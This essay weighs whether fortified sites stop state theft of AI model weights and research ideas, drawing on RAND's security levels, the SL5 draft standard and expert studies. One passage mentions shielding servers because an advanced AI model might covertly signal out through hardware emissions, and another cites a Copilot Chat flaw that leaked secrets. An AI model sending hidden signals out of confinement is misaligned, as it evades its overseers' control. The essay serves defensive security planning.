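# Does physical fortification stop state espionage? From Los Alamos to AI laboratories

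## What fortification means and how secrets leave a guarded site

Fortification is the physical protection of a site against unauthorized entry and observation. It includes fences, guards, controlled doors and rooms built to keep signals from escaping. The United States developed its first atomic bombs behind such barriers at Manhattan Project sites during the Second World War. Some security planners now want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to work behind similar barriers.

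People disagree about whether fortification stops another state's spies. Some argue that only a fortified site has any chance against a determined state. Others argue that walls don't block the main routes of theft, because secrets mostly leave with people who hold passes or through computer networks. Both can be right, since a wall can be necessary and still fail to prevent most thefts, so part of the dispute is about what "fortified" and "stop" mean. A third view is that protection against theft can serve as cover for hardening a site against attack. That would alarm any rival that counts on being able to sabotage the site, as rivals would under the proposed deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

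### Four kinds of protection

The word "fortified" covers at least four kinds of protection. Barriers to entry keep outsiders and their instruments away from the secret. Network isolation, or an air gap, keeps the site's computers disconnected from outside networks. Control of people includes vetting, exit searches, travel limits, and compartmentalization, which gives each person only the information their task requires. Hardening uses burial, blast protection, air defense, and backup power and cooling to keep a site working during sabotage or military attack.

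Planners often ask for several of these at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, describes what it would take to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND's strictest tier combines heavier guarding and supervised access for everyone with a completely isolated network and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. The measures do not include burial or air defense. RAND was studying theft and did not address how to keep a system running. The strictest tier even puts secrecy ahead of uptime, since staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network to fix a critical fault. A planner who fears only theft can accept the resulting downtime, but preventing downtime is the reason to fortify a site against bombs.

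### Five routes out

RAND listed 38 techniques for stealing AI model weights and found real cases of the vast majority of them. We can group these techniques into five routes to assess what physical fortification does.

An insider is a person with authorized access who passes on or removes what the site protects. Fences don't stop insiders, who enter with a valid pass. Guards can catch them only at the exit, and only if a search finds something they are carrying, such as a drive or a folder of papers. A shielded room blocks radio signals and phone calls, but an insider can still repeat at home what they learned inside. Recruitment also happens out of the guards' sight. RAND pointed out that a recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state and fit the story to the target, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that the scheme will slow it down. Some states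 train agents before they apply for the job. The useful checks against such agents are vetting and limits on how much any one employee can reach.

A remote intruder gets in with a stolen password or through a software flaw and copies files over the network. Fences and guards can't stop this, and neither can a shielded room if a data cable runs out of it. Disconnecting computers from outside networks, known as air-gapping, blocks this route and makes the attack partly physical. Typically the attacker infects an ordinary office machine, the malware copies itself onto a USB stick, and an employee carries the stick to the isolated computer. There the malware collects files and copies them onto a stick that is later carried back out. RAND cited a survey by the security firm ESET that identified 17 families of malware built to cross air gaps with USB devices over 15 years, all with suspected links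 to states. A guard can stop this kind of attack by confiscating every stick at the door. Air gaps also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks that run tests for leaks had about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year, though it is unclear whether that figure is for each network or all of them combined.

Fences and guards exist to stop physical entry. An intruder has to cross the perimeter, get through a door and reach a machine, and a guard can step in at each point. But the intruder may need very little time at the machine. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives full remote control of a device. Intruders can also use disguise, as thieves did when they posed as overnight janitors at the London office of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank and installed devices that recorded what employees typed. A perimeter also doesn't protect what leaves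 the site, such as a laptop in a hotel room.

Close access means collecting information from near the target, with a planted microphone, an altered machine or an antenna next door. A fence keeps listeners farther away, and emission shielding (often called TEMPEST) blocks the signals that electronic equipment leaks. Researchers have recovered decryption keys from outside a room by picking up electrical emissions with about $3,000 of equipment. Many experts think a full set of model weights can't feasibly be stolen this way because so little data leaks per second, but a key is much smaller and may be enough to decrypt the weights.

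Experts disagree about how much shielding is worth. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts to extend the RAND framework from weights to the techniques used to build models. Some with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted that shielded facilities and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money. Those from the intelligence world mostly called them essential against states. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the intelligence experts may know of cases that never became public, or may simply trust the methods they are used to.

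A compromised supplier can tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. The consultancy Gladstone AI, in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), warned that a national AI project built from the existing supply chain could carry hidden Chinese backdoors deep into its own data centers. A fence doesn't stop a delivery the site has ordered, and a guard who opens the crate cannot see an altered chip. The site has a better chance of stopping the theft later, because the altered part has to send its data somewhere. In a shielded room with no outside connection, it may collect a great deal of data but have no way to send it out. Suppliers can also hold copies of the secret on their own premises, which the site's fence does not protect.

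Real operations combine these routes. A spy might get a key through close access, then use it to take the file over the network. RAND therefore warned that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

### Objects, files and ideas

What a fence or a guard can do also depends on what the thief is taking.

An object, such as a machine part or a paper blueprint, has to leave the site through a door, where a guard can find it. Somebody may also notice later that it is gone.

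A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Model weights are unusually large files. RAND put frontier models at terabytes and expected them to grow. Their size helps the defender, who can limit outbound bandwidth, the amount of data that can leave a protected system in a given time. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to get out, and somebody may notice in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A two-terabyte file also fits on a portable drive that a person can carry out in a minute, so searching people at the door still matters, as does blocking computers from writing to drives.

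A person can carry an idea out of a guarded site in memory, without a network connection or a physical copy. RAND chose to study weights rather than architecture partly because a model's architecture is much smaller and can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took up the harder problem of protecting what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, one of the most valuable ideas in the field, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

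Stolen weights immediately give the thief one working model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

The categories overlap. The same training recipe may exist in code on a server, in a document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to train it. Guarding one copy closely does little to protect the recipe if another copy is on somebody's laptop.

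### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

"State espionage" covers a wide range of effort. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels.

| Level | Effort behind one operation | Typical attackers | What the matching security level offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Likely stops them |
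| 2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Likely stops most |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Likely stops them |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Likely stops most standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Could plausibly stop most |

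RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates together at level 3 because defending against either costs roughly the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they start with access that a syndicate would have to work for. The level 3 insider is someone acting on their own, such as a disgruntled employee. If a state recruits or plants an insider, that person has a level 4 or level 5 operation behind them, so meeting level 3 does not ensure protection against them.

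The security levels are cumulative. Level 2 introduces guarded data centers, and level 3 adds frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices. Level 4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights, and level 5 adds supervised access for everyone and the fully isolated network. For redundancy, RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. To protect algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add measures at the top level that affect employees' private lives, including travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

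The definition of the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), makes a weaker promise, with "could plausibly" in place of "likely". In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

The scale rests on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, and they disagreed sharply about the two highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nobody has settled this by testing a finished SL5 site, so the levels are best read as informed estimates of what each attacker would find difficult.

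### What "stop" can mean

In the strictest sense, to "stop" espionage means that the other state never gets the secret. This is hard because a defender has to succeed every time. If a site defeats 49 out of 50 operations, the chance that at least one of 25 independent attempts gets through is about 40 percent.

A weaker standard is to delay the theft of a secret. The benefit depends on how long the secret stays valuable, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some AI techniques give an advantage for only weeks while others may do so for years. A six-month delay is nearly as good as prevention for a short-lived technique, but it matters much less for a weapon design that will work for decades.

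Protection can also raise the cost of theft. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but that even the most capable states mount only a handful at level 5. A site that only a level 5 operation can rob is therefore out of reach of most operations, though it would still lose its secrets to a state that chose to use a level 5 operation against it. RAND cautions against relying too heavily on cost estimates, because states build tools and networks of agents over decades and reuse them, which makes one more theft much less expensive than the full cost suggests.

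The weakest standard is to detect a theft after it happens. Access logs, device sweeps and false documents planted to expose a leaker can all reveal one, and the victim can then close the route or arrest the spy. But detection cannot bring back a copied file or a remembered idea, and it often comes late or not at all. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. The known cases therefore overrepresent thieves who were caught, and a guarded site with no recorded theft may have lost secrets without anyone noticing.

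## The case that only fortified sites can stop a determined state

Planners who want AI companies to work in fortified sites claim that every other defense, such as isolating the network or vetting staff, will fail against a leading state unless a controlled building surrounds the work. They don't claim that fortification is enough by itself. Three detailed versions of this case exist, and they call for rather different buildings.

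### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that AI would become the top target of every intelligence agency once governments understood what it could do. He wants data centers to have no outside connections and to be as secure as the most secure military bases, with fortifications and an on-site response team. This would apply both to data centers that train models and to those that run finished ones. Researchers would all work in compartmented facilities (SCIFs), which US agencies use for their most sensitive secrets. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, published by AI Frontiers, says SCIFs tend to have thick concrete walls, armed guards and zones where phones are banned. Aschenbrenner thinks companies can't do all this alone, because only a government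 can threaten leakers with prison or draw on the expertise of its intelligence agencies. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a company's own crash program, China could probably still steal the model weights if it made the theft its top priority.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, including former special forces operators and people who had run hacking campaigns for states. They recommend building a new data center on undeveloped land far from any city, staffed by contractors with security clearances. They also want algorithm research moved out of city offices, where a spy with a laser microphone can pass for a business tenant. But they don't believe anyone can build a perfect fortress, and they want the project to run offensive operations against foreign spies and rival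 AI projects from the start.

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit effort, founded in March 2025, to work out how an AI company could reach Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. Lisa Thiergart said in her talk *Security* that she leads it with Phil Reiner, who runs a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the institute lists decision-makers from AI companies, data center operators and chip providers among the participants. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart and her co-authors thank OpenAI's security chief and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the standard. The Task Force wants companies to have the option of moving into fortified sites by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put full SL5 protection in place within six months of choosing to. It isn't asking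 them to move now.

### Why isolation needs a building

An air gap does not stop an intruder with a USB device or an eavesdropper with an antenna next door. In an ordinary office, it therefore protects mainly against remote attackers.

The Harrises worry more about leaked signals than many of RAND's experts, who feared that decryption keys could be stolen this way but not full sets of weights. The Harrises consider it plausible that some states can read the weights directly, but they redacted most of their evidence. The one demonstration they describe used a computer's power consumption to reconstruct the architecture of a small AI model, which is far less than copying terabytes of weights. Without the redacted material, readers have little reason to accept more than the weaker claim about keys, though that claim may be enough to justify shielding. The Foundation for American Innovation,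 in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, found that current standards rarely call for adequate emission controls outside classified settings, so a company that follows them will probably still be vulnerable to this kind of theft.

Most of the other measures also depend on walls and doors. Shielding has to enclose a space completely, because signals escape through an unprotected duct or cable. Guards can search everyone who leaves only if there are a few known exits. A two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a sensitive system, fails if an employee can slip in through a side door. This is the most convincing part of the case, because it doesn't depend on forecasts about AI or on secret evidence. But it establishes only the need for a sealed room with controlled doors, and an office building could contain one.

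The argument also assumes that a state will use people when hacking fails. Aschenbrenner expects China eventually to commit billions of dollars and thousands of employees, and perhaps special operations teams. He points out that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knows the key secrets. Intelligence professionals told the Harrises that Chinese security services pressure researchers abroad through relatives in China, first by limiting the relatives' healthcare or careers and later by imprisoning them. The Harrises' sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check these accounts.

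Walls give limited help against this kind of recruitment. AI researchers told the Harrises that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Aschenbrenner replies that perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so the company can use personnel controls such as vetting, separation from other teams and close monitoring. His example of successful secrecy is quantitative trading firms, private businesses that keep their edge even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour of conversation. He uses them to show that AI companies could resist ordinary economic espionage, but he thinks resisting an all-out Chinese effort would require much more.

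The Harrises also argue that in a race nobody can protect weights from theft without also protecting the data center from destruction. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data center, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. If that happened during a race with China, the developers would have to stop or move their work to a less secure site, where spies could steal it. The Harrises accept that this argument doesn't hold outside a race, presumably because the developers could wait for repairs.

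### Building before the need is certain

Long lead times are a concern in all three proposals. The Harrises report that a data center can take well over a year to build. Protection against leaking signals affects the whole layout, since servers have to stand away from the building's walls and air ducts have to run away from sensitive equipment. They therefore think owners can't add adequate protection to existing buildings. One security expert told them that level 4 measures would take 18 months to two years, and he and several others thought level 5 would almost certainly require entirely new facilities. The Task Force wants AI chips that can hide their data even from the computer they sit in, which also takes time because manufacturers have to put such features into the design before production starts.

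According to Aschenbrenner, a country that puts off security work could reach the edge of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with years of that work still to do. It would then have to either press ahead and hand the weights to China, or pause and risk losing its lead.

This is an argument for paying early to keep an option open, so it can hold even if the threat is uncertain. How much to pay still depends on when very capable AI arrives. Aschenbrenner treated 2027 as a realistic date for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across knowledge work. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The Harrises answer that the money wouldn't be wasted if AI took decades longer, because customers would still want the chips and the power. They would, but few of them would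 pay extra for shielded walls.

Building early also risks building to the wrong specification, which owners can't easily fix if they can't retrofit the building. The specifications are still changing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the US government, put a talk on the SL5 standard on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security, along with talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework (NIST, 2026). NIST's own *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) came out as a first draft in July 2026, with comments due by September 25. It follows the Trump administration's call for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

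Waiting for final standards may also be too slow. The Task Force mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029, so even if it meets that target, the protection could arrive after the models that need it.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The Task Force published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. It is an overlay on NIST's general catalog of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. This first version covers only the items that take years to prepare.

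All work on protected models happens on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to anyone else's networks. It can cover several of the company's buildings, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, as long as each meets the SL5 rules. Encrypted links join the buildings and may run over long-distance cables. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

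Within this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated systems for the machines that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run a model. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and run only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI models can try out new code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with fewer checks.

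Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits outbound bandwidth, and the limit has to protect the weights even if nobody notices an attempt to copy them. The Task Force hasn't set a number, because the right limit depends on the model's size. It assumes the weights are much larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send, and accepts that companies would need a different control if that stopped being true. Someone has to carry transfers above the limit on encrypted drives, so the limit works only if the company also controls what people take through the doors.

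Every machine and terminal on the network has to be in a Red Zone, a space built to Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell that muffles sound and blocks radio signals. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and kept shut. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Inside the weight enclaves, the server racks need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The Task Force wants this extra shielding partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

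People enter through mantraps, small chambers with two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorized person inside. At least two authorized people must always be present. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is left out in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Servers can't run inside a locked container, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies to a data hall. Even that may be too slow to stop an intruder from installing a malicious cable, but after an alarm the owner will know to check the machines before trusting them again.

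Five vetting tiers determine how closely the company checks and watches each employee. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances.

- Tier 1 covers basic corporate access. Staff sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company screens them again every 18 months.
- Tier 2 has the same basic agreement as tier 1.
- Tier 3 staff also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
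- Tier 4 staff give notice of their travel, and the company interviews them and their references.
- Tier 5 is for custodians of the weights. The company screens them every 13 months and restricts what they can do after they leave.

The tiers are hard to reconcile with the entry rules. Only tier 5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, yet every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone. As written, the rules would require a researcher who works there daily to have either a permanent escort or the vetting intended for weight custodians. The Task Force may have to relax the escort rule or put many more people in tier 5 than its description suggests.

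The draft doesn't require military guards, burial or blast protection, and it lists perimeter fencing only as an optional layer. Someone has to respond to alarms, but the Task Force doesn't specify soldiers or armed responders. The omission of guards may not mean much, because this version covers only measures that take a long time to put in place, and a company can hire guards in months. The omission of burial and blast walls means more, because builders have to decide on those before construction. The Task Force does want the systems to stay available, and which parts of ICD 705 apply depends on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms. Even so, the draft makes a case for compartmented facilities, and the case for a military base or a bunker needs a further argument.

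### What the draft leaves open

The biggest open question is whether a private company can vet people well enough. The Task Force considers its five vetting tiers the closest companies can come to government clearances, but companies can use only sources legally open to them. The Task Force asks whether companies will also need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

The other advocates disagree about how to screen staff. Aschenbrenner wants government clearances, backed by the threat of prison. National security professionals told the Harrises that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and ignores useful sources, including much public information online. The Harrises think well-chosen private firms could do the job better and faster, with the government recognizing their results. Neither side compares how many spies each method catches. A background check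 can't detect someone whom a foreign service recruits or threatens after hiring, which is a good reason for the continuous monitoring in all three proposals. The Task Force isn't sure how much of that monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California.

The draft would also let a company's chief security officer or site manager certify that a facility meets the rules. The Task Force asks how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. A security chief has a reason to be lenient when the employer wants to open the facility on schedule.

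Links between sites are another weak point. Former cyber operators told the Harrises that states already have ways to attack even dedicated fiber lines between data centers. The Task Force doesn't know whether several encryption devices in a row would protect such a line. It also requires companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but admits that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary. An isolated network still has to take in training data, so this problem would remain even if the building were perfectly secure.

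### What fortified work costs

Critics object that strict security would slow American AI companies too much. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors but would still serve the country, which is better off making 90 percent of the progress than having everything stolen. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, and the argument compares perfect protection with none, even though he believes companies could do much better with cheap measures. A fairer comparison would be between a fortified site and cheap security done well.

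Suppose a country's advantage is its speed of progress multiplied by the share of that progress it keeps secret. Fortification that slows progress by 10 percent then increases the advantage if it raises the share by more than about a ninth, for example from 50 to 56 percent. If it slows progress by 50 percent, the share has to more than double. Aschenbrenner gives no measurement of the slowdown or the share, so his reply shows only that fortification could be worth the slowdown.

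Some of the slowdown follows directly from the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Developers have to test and sign all code before it can run near the weights. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because weight enclaves can't connect to each other over a network and large amounts of data have to be moved between them on drives. The Task Force speculates that some training could work with one exchange of drives a day. If not, a company would have to fit its largest training run into a single facility, which would also give a saboteur a single target.

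The Harrises think falling behind China because clumsy security slowed companies down would be as bad as falling behind because of theft. They want companies, possibly with government subsidies, to develop tools that make secure work less disruptive, and they think usable prototypes could be ready within a year.

Isolation also costs a company sales, because it can't serve customers over the internet from a network with no outside connection. The Task Force expects this to matter less once a model is worth more for research inside the company than as a product. Until then, the company has to keep its best model off the market or run a copy outside the fortified site, where spies can target it. Aschenbrenner thinks people underrate this risk and worries that the data centers running finished models will have much weaker protection.

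Recruitment is another difficulty. The Harrises admit that some researchers won't leave San Francisco for a remote site under close surveillance, though they think many of the best would come because they see the work as a calling. A senior researcher told them that well over half the researchers at leading US labs were born abroad, so strict vetting could exclude or delay many of the people a project needs. The Harrises suggest expanding a program that helps US national laboratories hire foreigners.

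The Task Force's rules would allow offices in San Francisco, which makes hiring easier but leaves the company relying on its shielding for protection from whoever rents the space next door. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay on giving outside auditors secure access to AI models, also favors building SCIFs near their users. It names maintenance and inconvenience as the two main drawbacks and estimates that SCIFs in AI hubs and universities could easily be worth the money. But a researcher at a fortified lab would spend every working day in one, while an auditor may need it only during an audit.

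## The case that walls miss the main routes of theft

A guard at the gate can check whether someone has permission to enter but not what they will do with what they learn inside, and the most damaging thief usually has permission. Even a perfect search at the exit can't find a secret that someone has memorized, and a thief who comes in over the network doesn't pass through the gate at all. Critics of fortification conclude that companies should spend their money on vetting staff, limiting what each employee can see and monitoring what they do with it. They argue that spending on walls leaves less money for these measures.

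### The authorized thief

Some of the best evidence comes from heavily guarded sites. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders commit a large fraction of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear facilities. In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances investigators know, an insider either took the material or helped. In the other cases, nobody noticed that material was missing, and Bunn and Sagan see every reason to believe insiders took that too.

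The guards at those sites could at least look for an object. An AI researcher with a valid pass, as the atomic spies had, may not need to carry anything out, and the researcher's knowledge can still be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved about every eight months the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance. At that rate, obtaining a full year of the field's progress would help about as much as tripling one's computing power. One company's secrets are worth less than that, because the estimate covers language models in general and many of the techniques are public.

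Thieves can break in over a network without entering the building. According to the summary of the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, computer systems have millions of components, and their owners have never heard of around 98 percent of them. Many of these components can cause a catastrophic security failure, and most US agencies have suffered several breaches. Government agencies generally have guards at the door, but guards can't stop someone who gets in through an obscure piece of software.

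### What RAND's experts feared most

The most detailed evidence about AI companies comes from a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published in July 2026. Its 20 participants were experts in fields such as security engineering, hardware security and human intelligence (collecting secrets through people). They first filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defenses would work. Ten then met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, while the other ten contributed in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

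The experts answered yes or no to whether each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out a given attack. The researchers combined these answers into feasibility scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then compared attackers' abilities with the experts' ratings of the defenses to find security levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

A high score shows that many experts thought an attack was feasible, but not how often thieves use it or how much they get from it. The study describes the results only in words. It refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, and the scores don't appear anywhere else in the study. RAND's 2024 study of model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, included a capability assessment table. Without a similar table for algorithmic insights, outsiders can't tell whether one attack narrowly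 outranked another or how many experts dissented.

Of the 44 attack techniques on the list, 38 come from the study of weights and six are new. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. Only three of them specialized in it, so the ranking doesn't simply reflect specialists promoting their own field.

Much of this collection happens away from the workplace. At a conference, an agent can steer a friendly technical conversation toward the details they want, and the researcher may never realize that anyone targeted them. Extortion often starts with a favor that seems harmless. The agent later explains that the favor was a crime and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps helping. Former employees take what they know to their next job, sometimes without recognizing that it belongs to their old employer. A state can also invest in a company or give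 it a grant, then use the money as leverage for access.

Several attacks that a fence wouldn't prevent seemed feasible even for RAND's weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000. These included using exposed passwords, finding badly configured systems, tricking staff, exploiting former employees and tampering with software that the company downloads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the attacks' success mainly to human and process failures at the company.

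AI tools add another route that guards can't see. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal one team's methods to an employee who isn't allowed to open that team's files. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract access keys and source code from private repositories.

Walls can help against some of the techniques on the list. Three of the six new ones involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from devices hidden inside it, and reading someone's screen over their shoulder. These threaten ideas more than weights, because a glimpse of a whiteboard may be enough to reveal an idea. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, security testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about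 half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Covered windows and controlled rooms help against this kind of theft, though they don't stop a colleague from looking at the next desk.

Some cybersecurity specialists disagreed with most of the intelligence specialists about how far to take such protection. Those intelligence specialists thought shielding was essential against states. The study doesn't give the number of people on each side.

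Measures that slow down research were also highly controversial. Those who wanted strong security and those who worried about the expense generally agreed that it was needed and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how valuable those secrets are, which the researchers deliberately didn't judge.

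### Compartmentalization level by level

If a company can't reliably tell which employee is a spy, it can limit how much any one employee knows. The experts strongly agreed that compartmentalization is fundamental to protecting algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional AI company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than its competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data so she can decide which data to collect next.

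With no security measures, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. The five security levels change what happens:

- At level 1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange. Any employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs only one stolen login.
- At level 2, only the training team and people with a clear need can open its files. Chen's manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary instead of the recipe. This depends on managers using good judgment.
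- At level 3, each team's work becomes a formal compartment with a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces who can enter. Someone on the training team writes a summary that leaves out the actual techniques. The company logs the transfer, and an alert goes off because these two compartments have never exchanged material before. A spy who kept asking different teams for information would leave a visible pattern.
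- At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks. An intruder who controls every server in her compartment still can't read the recipe.
- At level 5, the teams work in separate shielded facilities, and Chen doesn't know who is on the training team. Her request goes through administrators who can't see the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people take it on a removable drive to a handover point.

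Dividing secrets among teams limits the damage from a recruited insider more than it lowers the chance of recruitment. Suppose a state has a 30 percent chance of recruiting someone in each of four teams, and success in one team doesn't change the odds in the others. If every employee can see everything, the company has about a 76 percent chance of losing all its secrets. With perfect compartments, it still has about a 76 percent chance of losing something, but less than a 1 percent chance of losing all four teams' work. Real recruitment attempts aren't independent, since one spy can tell a foreign service whom to approach next.

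Compartments are less useful when a single idea contains most of the value. A company can limit how many people know the idea, but any of them can still explain it in conversation. Some people also have to know how the parts fit together, because training a model combines the work of several teams. At level 3, the company assembles the sensitive components only while a job needs them, then removes the result or restricts access to it. This leaves fewer complete copies, but someone still needs access to investigate when a job fails. Compartments also cannot hide what a product reveals to its users. Competitors noticed the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and could copy it without a spy.

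### The price for research

Chen gets an answer to her question, but she can't browse the recipe and notice something nobody thought to tell her. At level 5, each follow-up question has to go through the administrators and couriers again. Research often advances when someone combines ideas from two areas, and the strictest compartments make this difficult. Staff in the most sensitive compartments can't also belong to another one, and changing compartments may require a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this ban on shared staff particularly challenging for AI research.

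The lower levels disrupt work much less. Level 2 mostly requires good habits and ordinary security software, while level 3 adds noticeable restrictions that some defense contractors already accept. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works. The researchers expect protecting ideas to reduce productivity more than protecting weights would, because a company can lock weights in one place but has to restrict people, conversations and documents to protect ideas.

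Critics of walls have no measurement of the slowdown in research, just as Aschenbrenner has none behind his illustrative 10 percent. A company that rejected a fortified site to avoid slowing research could lose just as much speed by enforcing strict compartments in an ordinary office.

### The walls return at the top

At level 5, even the alternative to walls requires more physical fortification. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider isolated, physically hardened facilities with emission shielding a fundamental requirement, and they warn that a company might need several. They cite the US standard for compartmented facilities, as the SL5 draft does, so "hardened" here means resistant to intruders and eavesdroppers. Their list doesn't include burial or blast protection.

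Unlike a perimeter fence, these walls also separate employees from one another, so that someone recruited as a spy in one building can't wander into the next or overhear its staff. The other level 5 measures include government clearances or equivalent vetting, a ban on remote work, travel limits and possibly on-site living quarters. The study doesn't present the building as a substitute for such controls on staff.

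The study adds no physical measures at levels 1 and 2 beyond those RAND already required for weights. At level 3 it adds one, stopping people from looking through windows, and at level 4 it adds seven, including soundproof rooms, radio shielding and perimeter sensors. This progression supports the critics if the attacker is a criminal group or a disgruntled employee, but counts against them if it is a leading state. The researchers describe what protection against each attacker would require and leave companies to decide whether they need it.

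As advocates of fortified sites argue, several safeguards against insiders also depend on a controlled door. Level 4 calls for searches when staff leave secure areas. After prosecutors charged the former Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing AI secrets, Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) quoted Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank. He said insider theft is hard to catch without a camera constantly watching employees or checks every time they leave the building.

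### Why insider thefts don't make walls useless

Guards at a site affect who is left to steal from it, so even if insiders commit most thefts there, it doesn't follow that walls do little good.

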